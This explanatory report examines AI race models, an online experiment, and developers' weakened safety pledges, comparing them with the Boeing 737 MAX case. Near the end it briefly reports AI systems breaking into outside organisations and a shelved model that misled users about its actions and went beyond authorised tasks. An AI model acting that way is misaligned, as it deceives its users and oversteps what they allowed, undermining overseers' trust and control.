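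Even with these exceptions, total ignorance is always the safest condition in the model. Today's developers are far from total ignorance, because a company that sells access to its models also shows its rivals roughly what those models can do. The worst results for public information also depend on the developer with the best score being certain to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the model and find that public information is more dangerous than private information only when a small lead makes winning almost certain.

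### Which assumptions matter most

The model assumes that any increase in safety slows development, but competition might even increase the kind of safety work that also improves a product. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models companies that build competing products on another company's language model, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice. An agency whose chatbot makes fewer costly mistakes can win business from the others, so competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The company that supplies the language model may spend too little, because it receives only part of the benefit of making it safer.

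Relaxing this assumption therefore lowers the danger, but mostly from faults that customers notice. Tsoy's analysis covers frequent, limited errors and excludes catastrophic ones. A precaution against a disaster that has never happened brings in few customers, so a developer in a close race would still be tempted to skip it. Askell and colleagues also point out that their argument holds even if safety work speeds up development, as long as spending the same money elsewhere would speed it up more.

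In the model, a team that loses the race can do no harm. If a losing developer could also cause a disaster, perhaps while testing its own system, the danger would rise. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that each competitor then invests less in safety, because its own precautions remove only part of the risk. A developer might reasonably see little point in giving up the lead to prevent an accident that its rival could cause anyway.

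How teams value the outcomes matters just as much. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster is equally bad for every team. At *e* = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster, so a team that expects to lose has no reason to avoid one. Few people would consider a competitor's success as bad as human extinction. If losing is only a tenth as bad for a team as a disaster, its enmity is 0.1, and the danger is much lower than in the table above. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) builds on this point by letting the harm from uncontrolled AI outweigh the benefit of a risky win. This reduces the danger only if developers believe that the disaster could happen.

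The teams also choose only once, although real developers make the same kind of decision for years. Over repeated rounds, developers can build trust and punish a rival that cuts corners, so Askell and colleagues warn that one-round games make cooperation look harder than it is. But repetition can also prolong the race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms that meet repeatedly may pause together or race forever, depending partly on how fast safety research advances. If AI improved so quickly that one round decided everything, the assumption that teams choose only once would be nearly accurate.

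When developers compete over repeated rounds, the knowledge about each other that makes a single round more dangerous may also make an agreement to slow down possible. Developers can't keep such an agreement unless each can see whether the others are keeping it. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

The assumption that developers have equal enmity affects the result. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is Δ/*e*, where Δ is the leader's advantage in capability and *e* is the runner-up's enmity, because the level depends on the choice facing the runner-up. With a gap of 0.3, a runner-up with an enmity of 1 forces even a well-meaning leader down to a safety level of 0.3. If the runner-up's enmity were 0.25, the leader could keep complete safety. Unequal enmity can therefore raise or lower the danger, depending on who is behind.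 In 2018 OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project came close to building AGI first. The model implies that such a promise does the most good when the company that made it is close behind and the leader believes it.

Developers don't know exactly how much risk they are taking, and Rendall and colleagues expect even those who try to act responsibly to disagree about what is safe. Suppose two equally capable developers both want a 90 percent chance of success. If one overrates its safety tests, it will stop working on safety too early and will likely release its system before a developer that judged the risk correctly or was too cautious. The winner will therefore tend to be a developer that underestimated the danger, though it may never have decided to cut corners.

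## What do newer models and experiments add?

A developer might hurry even if it didn't care about beating anyone. Money is worth more the sooner it is earned, and a developer may selfishly count only its own losses from an accident that would ruin everybody. Armstrong and colleagues didn't try to separate these motives from the wish to win. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) puts all three motives into one model, then removes some of them to see how much developers still hurry.

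### What makes developers hurry

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a critical period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each choose what share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. They devote a fixed 5 percent to safety research and use the rest to serve customers.

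Using an AI system of a given capability carries some risk every month, and training a more capable one adds risk because nobody yet knows how it will behave. Safety research reduces both risks. With Gan's numbers, a year of research cuts the risk at every later stage by about 64 percent. A developer that slows down therefore faces the monthly risk for longer, but it knows more about how to control its systems when it reaches each stage.

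The danger is a shared hazard, a risk that one party creates by moving fast but everyone bears. A catastrophe at one developer destroys what all three hoped to earn, but each considers only its own loss.

Gan measures danger by adding up the monthly risks over the whole period. A total of *H* means that the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), so a total of 1.39 corresponds to 75 percent. Let *V* be the amount by which one more month of delay would reduce that total. If all the developers wait a month together, they gain *V* and lose *r*, the cost of getting their earnings a month later. If one of *N* developers waits alone, it removes only *V*/*N* of the danger, still loses *r*, and also loses some of its chance of winning the prize, which is commercial leadership. Waiting alone is worthwhile only if:

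*V*/*N* ≥ *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*

Here κ measures how much a month's head start improves a developer's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to earn. Multiplying both sides by *N* gives:

*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Gan uses *N* = 3, *r* = 0.0025, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. With these values, a racing developer accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the total by at least 0.0825, of which 0.075 comes from the contest. Under a common rule, a limit that binds every competitor at once, the developers would accept the month if it lowered the total by at least 0.0025, one thirty-third as much. The table shows how much each motive changes the outcome.

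| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the critical period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| They choose separately, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| A common rule that allows at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

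If Gan removes the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls by 63 points, which is about 91 percent of the 69-point gap between racing and a common rule. If he first makes developers count all the danger they add, removing the contest closes only 39 percent of the gap. The order matters because the two motives multiply each other. A developer that counts a third of the danger gives every private reason for speed three times the weight. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for about 65 percent of the gap.

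The common rule in the table maximises the developers' joint earnings. Although it leaves out harm to anyone else, it almost stops capability research for years. With only a year of extra time, the chance of catastrophe remains close to one half.

### Where Gan's numbers come from

The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs that Gan took from a worked example, in which forecasters at the AI Futures Project gave their own judgement of how an unrestrained race might go. He then chose the value of κ that makes racing developers spend half their computing power on capability, as he had assumed they would. The model is therefore not independent evidence that a race would end in catastrophe three times out of four. It adds a comparison with the other rows, given that assumption.

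Part of the comparison still holds when the inputs change. If the critical period lasts 36 months at full speed instead of 18, a common rule lengthens it to 84 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 4 percent. If racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, but the contest then accounts for only 44 percent of the gap on average.

The calibration fails when the danger is below about 11.8 percent, because impatience and the shared hazard are then enough to push developers past the assumed speed without any contest. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. He reasonably argues that the danger in a full-speed race should be higher than these general estimates, but someone who accepts the survey figures as they stand can't use his results to blame the contest.

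The benefit of delay also depends on what developers learn from safety research in the meantime. If they learned nothing, waiting would only prolong their exposure, and in the model even a common rule wouldn't slow them down. Gan inferred the pace of learning from another of the AI Futures Project's judgements, that strict government oversight would cut the 75 percent to about 40 percent.

### Restraint, publication and audits

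If only one of the three developers adopts the common rule's pace, its rivals slow down only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That reduction is 27 percent of what the rule would achieve if it bound everyone. The restrained developer would gain by speeding up again, so a voluntary promise wouldn't last.

Open publication does much better, at least in the ideal case where every developer publishes its capability discoveries immediately. Nobody can get ahead, so the contest disappears. Each discovery also advances every developer, so each has to weigh the whole danger against its own impatience. They slow down to the pace the common rule would set, without anyone imposing it. In practice, companies publish late and keep some work private, which restores part of the contest. Publication would also help foreign competitors, whom Gan's model leaves out.

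Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord is a voluntary commitment to safety controls and audits that doesn't limit speed, so in the model each company gains as much from hurrying as before. If audits led every developer to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5, racing developers would put all the rest into capability, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. With the same spending on safety, a common rule would reduce it to 4.1 percent. The 21-point fall is still worthwhile, and it is more than one developer's restraint achieves. But the accord doesn't require that much safety research, and Gan doesn't model how well the audits would work.

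### Would a worse catastrophe deter anyone?

One might expect developers to stop racing if the possible disaster were bad enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that its size makes no difference. Two states can each deploy AGI at a cost of *I*. With probability π (a different quantity from Gan's), the AGI is safe and worth *V*, of which the state that came second gets a share *S*. Otherwise both states lose *D*. The expected payoffs are:

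Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

A state that has to choose between leading and following compares these two lines. The expected loss from the disaster, (1 − π)*D*, appears in both, so it cancels out. The state deploys once *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π), whatever *D* is.

In an invented example, *V* = 100, *I* = 10, *D* = 200, the chance of safety is even and the loser gets nothing. Leading is worth −60 and following −100. If the disaster is ten times worse, these fall to −960 and −1,000. Leading is better by 40 in both cases, so the state prefers to lead, even though it would much rather nobody deployed. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of *V* in which a state deploys despite expecting a loss. In this example it runs from 20 to 220, and the tenfold disaster extends it to 2,020.

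Fear of a disaster can even make states race harder. Suppose each state believes that its own AGI has a 60 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 50 percent. Its preference for leading is then 70 with the smaller disaster and 250 with the larger one, because a worse disaster makes it more important to keep a rival it considers less careful from going first. Tan notes that the heads of several AI companies have justified joining the race in roughly this way.

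Sharing the prize would weaken the incentive, but the loser's share would have to be large for the states to wait as long as is best for both together. In the example with *D* = 200, it would have to be about 48 percent.

All this assumes that if one state holds back, the other deploys at that moment and with the same risk. Tan defends this assumption by saying that the race is already under way. He contrasts his result with a model by three researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, in which states decide before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misalignment would outweigh the benefit of being first.

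*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also gives states a choice to pause. Two states each pause or race, and a racing winner causes a catastrophe 15 percent of the time, a figure that the authors chose after looking at expert surveys. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth nothing in the harshest version, and a catastrophe costs *C*. If the rivals are equally capable and both pause, each has an even chance of winning, worth 0.5. A state that races against a pausing rival raises its chance to about 82 percent, so racing is worth:

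0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*)

This is more than 0.5 if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, and less if it is twice as bad. By the formulas, the turning point is a catastrophe about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Above that, neither state wants to break a mutual pause. If the rival is already racing, however, pausing makes sense only when the catastrophe is at least about 8.9 times as bad as winning is good.

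When one state has a 90 percent chance of winning, it would pause, even against a racing opponent, once a catastrophe was about as bad as winning is good. The weaker state would keep racing until a catastrophe was about 3.7 times that bad, because rushing is its only real chance of catching up.

The two models reach different results because they rest on different assumptions about how much one party's restraint lowers the total risk. In Tan's model, it doesn't lower the risk at all. In the other, a state that pauses while its rival races cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15 to about 12 percent, which matters only if the stakes are enormous. If the rival is also pausing, the state's own pause removes the remaining 12 percent. Human extinction would presumably be more than nine times as bad as winning is good, but governments may not believe it could happen. If they don't, a limited disaster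 might persuade them and make a pause more attractive. Tan, however, expects such warning shots to change nothing because the winner would still take everything.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that can change speed at any time and react to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a steady pace *g*, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1. While the more advanced firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability grows.

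If both firms slow from top speed to the pace of safety, each gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)(α − β). When the risk of disaster is below that rate, they can't sustain a safe pace. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more, (1 − *g*)α, because the rival's progress still hurts it. Above this higher rate, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm in the lead would rather slow down even if its rival never does. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. Between them, both racing and restraint are stable, and the firms may end up racing even though both would earn more by slowing down.

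A leader can make both firms safer by pausing because the danger depends on the most advanced system. Safety knowledge catches up during the pause, and both firms stay safer until the rival overtakes. The states in Tan's model have no such period. Fudenberg and Koh also vary the probability of disaster, while Tan varies its severity, so their conclusions conflict less than they seem to.

Tan's assumption probably fits the last days of a race, when a rival is about to deploy and nobody has time to learn anything. The other model fits an earlier stage better, but even then the leader may not slow down when the risk is high. If capability is already far ahead of safety, the leader keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long and be dangerous in the meantime. The same firms might therefore have slowed down if they had faced the choice earlier.

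Secrecy makes restraint harder. If the safe pace is half of top speed, a firm that can hide its progress for six months could gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival noticed. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could help rivals notice sooner. When the risk is high enough, though, firms in their model can sustain a safe pace no matter how long detection takes.

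### Does the number of competitors matter?

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, more teams usually meant more danger. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion using a different model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and the chance that AGI leads to doom rises.

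They also find a critical market size. Firms in markets below this size expect to gain from reaching AGI, while those in larger markets race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, much like Tan's states. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the chance of doom depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. Merging firms or regulating their resources can therefore help in only some markets.

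In Gan's model, every developer has its own computing power, so a new competitor doesn't take resources from the others. When two developers race, they spend 11 percent of their computing power on capability, and the risk of catastrophe is 53 percent. With three, they spend 50 percent and the risk is 75 percent. With four or five, spending reaches the maximum of 95 percent and the risk is 81 percent. Most of the increase in risk comes with the third developer, so preventing a fifth company from entering would do little to reduce the risk in this calibration.

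These figures assume that the industry's total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of developers. If each new developer adds its own danger, developers may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one developer to five. Making the prize less dependent on speed can reduce the risk as much as removing a competitor. If a head start improved the odds only half as much, the risk with three developers would be 49 percent, slightly less than with two in the original version.

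### What happened when people played the game

Developers in these models calculate their best choice exactly, which real people may not do. *To Regulate or Not* (2020), by the computer scientist The Anh Han and three colleagues, had already relaxed this assumption. Its developers repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe work and copy whatever succeeds. If someone can win quickly, developers who ignore safety tend to win, and rules can help when their haste does society more harm than good. If the race is long, society may under some conditions benefit from more risk-taking, and enforcing caution would then do harm. However, unsafe work in this model risks only a setback, which is far milder than an unrecoverable mistake.

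Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a similar game online. They analysed data from 338 participants recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, safe development moved a player forward by 1 step and unsafe development by 1.5. If both players made the same choice, each immediately earned 2 points for unsafe development or 1 for safe development. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one, for an average of nine.

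The player who had gone further won 100 points, and players who tied split them. A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

At the 90 percent maximum, two players who always chose safe development could each expect about 59 points, and two who always chose unsafe development about 7. Participants still often chose unsafe development. Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60, and that their general willingness to take risks would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

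The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people copied their opponents. For a player who was level in the race and had just chosen safe development, the odds of switching to unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. That would raise a 50 percent chance of choosing unsafe development to about 65 percent.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safely, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of an unsafe choice by about 26 percent, but this result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048). It was no longer significant when the researchers excluded each player's first choice (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen unsafely while their opponent chose safely, being further ahead slightly raised the estimated odds of an unsafe choice.

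Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether competition made people less careful. The setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas the AI race argument concerns harm to everyone. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the copying as proof that one player's unsafe choice caused the next, because each choice depended on everything that had happened earlier in the game. The copying does resemble the gradual decline in safety that Armstrong and colleagues imagined, but the players were members of the public with a few points at stake. Nobody has run such an experiment on the people who decide when to release a frontier model.

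## Has competition made AI developers cut corners?

Developers of frontier models leave a record of test schedules, published policies and release dates. A case in that record supports the claim that competition lowers caution if a developer dropped, shortened or delayed a safeguard and someone in a position to know gave competition as the reason. A rushed release isn't enough by itself, because the company may have wanted to please its investors or may have thought the safeguard was useless.

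### Shorter tests and late documents

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Testers had six months to examine GPT-4, released in 2023, but two years later they sometimes had less than a week. One tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The Financial Times spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, who also said the tests had become less thorough, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

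Testimony from eight insiders is good evidence that OpenAI shortened its tests, but weaker evidence that competition was the reason, since the published accounts mention Google, Meta and xAI mainly as background. The timing fits the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks. OpenAI had few close rivals when it tested GPT-4 and several by 2025. By then it had also automated part of the testing. The Decoder describes its 2025 procedure as automated tests supplemented by in-depth reviews, which could take much less time without being worse. But automation doesn't explain why people inside the company thought the tests were less thorough.

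Other developers released models before publishing the documents that should have come with them. A model card (some companies call it a system card) describes how a developer tested a model and what dangers it found. Google opened an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called experimental, to the public on 25 March 2025 and published the first model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published a model card on 20 August.

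During those weeks, outsiders had no model card to check. Google and xAI may still have done the tests on time, and neither blamed competition for the delay. These cases therefore meet only the first condition, and they meet it only if publishing the results counts as a safeguard.

### A rule that depends on rivals

A safety framework is a developer's published policy stating which safeguards it requires at which level of capability. OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. In April 2025, days after the report on shortened tests, the company added a clause about competitors. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It would first have to do the following:

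- confirm that the risks had really changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

These conditions rule out simply copying the most careless competitor, but the third is easier to meet than it looks. Once a rival has released a system that helps people build a dangerous weapon, a second such system may add little to the danger. OpenAI could then lower its standards and truthfully report that the overall risk had hardly changed. How far it could lower them would depend on the least careful company capable of building such a system.

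*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that critics of the clause include Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI. The clause shows that OpenAI expected competition to affect its standards. But it only gives the company permission, so OpenAI would be cutting corners only if it used the clause.

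### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic went further in February 2026. It had published the industry's first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards for a model that reached a given capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. If Anthropic couldn't put them in place in time, it was supposed to pause. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

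Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer contains the promise to pause. It attributes the change to a "collective action problem". The company argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

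The new policy still requires Anthropic to delay a highly capable model in two situations. "Highly capable" broadly means that the model could automate or dramatically speed up the work of leading research teams in fields that affect international security.

1. Anthropic is clearly in the lead, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
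2. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It must then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither rule applies in a close race against even one careless competitor, the situation that people worried about an AI race fear most. Anthropic could still choose to pause, and it added a sentence saying so in April 2026, according to its history of the policy (2026). Version 3.4, which took effect in July, still has an appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors do.

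This is the clearest case of the kind described at the start of this section, because the company weakened a commitment and gave competition as a reason. Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons in its post announcing the change. It wrote that it often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth instead. Some of the strictest safeguards also seemed impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a RAND study that found that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

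Another problem with the old policy, according to Williams and Freund, was that it gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could force the company to pause.

Competition probably mattered even where Anthropic gave a technical reason, since a company without rivals could simply have waited for better tests and safeguards.

The timing also suggests that the old rules had begun to constrain the company. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to explain in detail how it had dealt with the danger of a model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy replaced that threshold with a higher one and turned the obligation into a recommendation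 for the whole industry. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and the new policy requires regular reports on the risks of its models, so it kept part of the reporting that the old rule would have required.

### What critics made of it

In Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, Shakeel Hashim objected to Anthropic's statement that it "cannot" commit to certain practices alone, and thought "will not" would be more accurate. He accepted the company's reasoning on its own terms, since withholding one dangerous model does little good if a rival releases another. But he concluded that voluntary commitments don't work if even the developer with the strongest reputation for safety can't keep them.

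Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Hashim that a company that stopped building frontier models while others continued would lose its credibility to talk about the risks. Semafor quotes an Anthropic executive as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". These arguments may be sincere, but one would also expect them from a company that earns its money by staying at the frontier.

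In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz treats the change as a matter of trust and asks how far Anthropic broke its promises. That depends partly on how firm the promise was. Williams and Freund point out that the policy's first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from 2024, widened this exception to cover any developer about to cross one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Even so, many people took the promise as binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them.

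Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also note that the company didn't lower any existing safeguard. Most of what it gave up was a commitment to stronger safeguards in the future, including protection against theft by hostile states.

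They worried more that a rival might use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken its own framework without adopting the new reports. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that, according to expert reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause by July 2026. This looks like a race to the bottom in written promises, though it doesn't prove that one company's retreat caused another's.

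Safety frameworks have also encouraged companies to copy one another's precautions. Anthropic had hoped for what it calls a "race to the top", and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its first one. Anthropic says its old policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and some competitors introduced similar ones.

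### The pauses of 2026

AI developers have sometimes stopped some of their work despite competition, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026. In *Path to Astra*, published that September, OpenAI described pausing some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and holding back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Late in September it again halted training of some of its most advanced models, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Anthropic said in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

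These pauses were real safety measures, and no binding promise required the companies to take them. But they followed incidents in which the companies' own AI systems had broken into outside organisations. The known faults needed fixing, governments were asking questions, and another breach might have hurt the companies more than losing a few weeks of training. Since OpenAI and Anthropic were in trouble at about the same time, each had less reason to fear that its main rival would get ahead.

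OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain in this way, because it followed the model's results in internal tests. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more likely than its predecessor to mislead users about what it had done and to go beyond the tasks they had authorised. It was also better at writing and at completing long tasks without help, according to reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. OpenAI announced the decision the day before its annual developer conference, when a new model would have been especially welcome.

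OpenAI therefore gave up something valuable because of a safety test, but it didn't leave the market to its rivals. It had introduced GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two smaller models the week before, and a spokesperson promised more models soon. The faults it found would also have annoyed customers, and competition can make developers more careful about such faults, as in Tsoy's model. The decision is weaker evidence about whether OpenAI would hold back a model that customers loved but that carried a small risk of catastrophe.

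There is even less public information about Meta's case. In September 2026 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the company had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, the Indian outlet ETV Bharat reported. He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, so he had a reason to present Meta as careful. Technology companies also often delay products that aren't ready.

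These cases show that a developer can accept a delay of some weeks, or give up one model, even in a close race. No developer is yet known to have given up its place at the frontier. Except in the cases of the shelved model and perhaps Meta's, the developers slowed down after something had gone wrong. Slowing down at that point wouldn't help if the first serious accident were unrecoverable.

### How the developers compare

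The Future of Life Institute has experts grade leading AI companies on safety about twice a year. It does so partly to counteract competitive pressure, by making careless companies look bad beside careful ones. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and six areas, including how they assess risks and how they plan to control far more capable systems. The table compares its overall grades with those in the *AI Safety Index* (2025) for the companies whose grades can be tracked from one summer to the next.

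| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F |

The grades are poor but don't show a general collapse. Only xAI clearly got worse. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place between the last two rounds, and the reviewers ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in 2026 because it ran a wider range of tests and worked with outside testers. But they also found that the leading companies had weakened their promises to pause, so a company can apparently test its models more thoroughly while promising less about how it will act on the results.

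Companies under similar pressure evidently make different choices, which also suggests that competition is not a complete explanation. Anthropic received the best grade and xAI failed, although they sell similar products in the same country. The Future of Life Institute put Mistral, the leading European developer, in last place even though the European Union has some of the strictest AI rules. DeepSeek also failed, and its early research didn't depend on impatient outside investors.

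Fortune (2025) reported that in December 2025 the panel gave every company a D or an F for "existential safety", the area most relevant to losing control of AI. Tegmark blamed the lack of regulation. Another cause may be that nobody knows how to control superintelligence, in which case even a developer with no rivals would get a bad grade for trying to build it.

The grades are limited evidence. Only five of the eight companies graded that December answered the panel's survey, so the reviewers relied heavily on what companies chose to publish. A company that tests carefully but publishes little could score worse than one that publishes impressive plans. The institute also has its own position on how strictly governments should control AI, although an outside panel does the grading.

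### What investigators found at Boeing

Investigators of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes had far better access to Boeing's decisions than anyone has had to an AI developer's. In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling short-haul airliner with engines that used much less fuel. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft. In July 2011, American Airlines, a longtime Boeing customer, ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus. Within weeks, Boeing decided to build the MAX by putting new engines on its existing 737, which would be quicker and cheaper than designing a new aircraft.

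The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which affected how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down without pilot input. It relied on a single sensor at a time. When that sensor gave false readings, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

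In September 2020, after an 18-month inquiry, the majority staff of the US House of Representatives' transportation committee reported that Boeing had been under great financial pressure to compete with the A320neo, and that this had led it to cut costs, protect the schedule and avoid slowing production. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from older 737s to the MAX without expensive simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if such training proved necessary. This gave the company a reason to downplay MCAS, and the pilots' manuals didn't explain it.

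The committee also found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly in a simulator, and found the result catastrophic. Boeing continued to assume that pilots would react within about four seconds. In 2019, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries reported signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who checked the aircraft on the American regulator's behalf.

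Other inquiries put less weight on competition. Indonesia's accident investigators listed nine factors behind the Lion Air crash, including Boeing's assumptions about pilots, the reliance on a single sensor, a badly calibrated replacement part, and maintenance and crew errors. A committee appointed by the US transportation secretary concluded in 2020 that certifying the MAX as a new type of aircraft wouldn't have made it safer. Airbus faced the same competition, and the A320neo has had no comparable crashes. Rivalry with Airbus explains Boeing's hurry much better than it explains why the company relied so heavily on one sensor.

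The 737 MAX case still shows that competition can weaken precautions in an old, closely regulated industry where accidents are very expensive for the manufacturer. Askell and colleagues expected regulators, courts and customers to keep such companies careful, but Boeing's regulator had left much of the checking to the company. Frontier AI developers also check their own work, with less outside supervision, and Williams and Freund write that Anthropic will in effect be "grading its own homework". After the second crash, regulators grounded every 737 MAX for more than a year and a half while Boeing corrected the software, a remedy that would work for AI only if people could still switch the dangerous system off.

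### Why the cause is hard to prove

The House committee could read hundreds of thousands of pages of internal records and question Boeing's managers. Nobody has published a similar investigation of how a frontier developer decided to shorten its tests. Most of the evidence comes from the companies or from employees who spoke anonymously, and both may have reasons to leave things out.

Competition is also a convenient excuse. A company that says "we would be more careful if the others were" sounds responsible while blaming its competitors, so Anthropic's explanation of its new policy isn't proof of its motives. But a company that skips a test to beat a competitor is unlikely to announce it. Readers of the public record could therefore overestimate the effect of competition on published policies and overlook its effect on everyday decisions.

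Every frontier developer has rivals, so there is no comparison group to show what developers would do without competition. Comparing OpenAI in 2023 with OpenAI in 2025 doesn't isolate the effect of competition either, because over that time its tests also improved, it released models more often, and it had more customers and investors to satisfy. Nobody can remove the contest for a real company and keep the impatience, as Gan could in his model.

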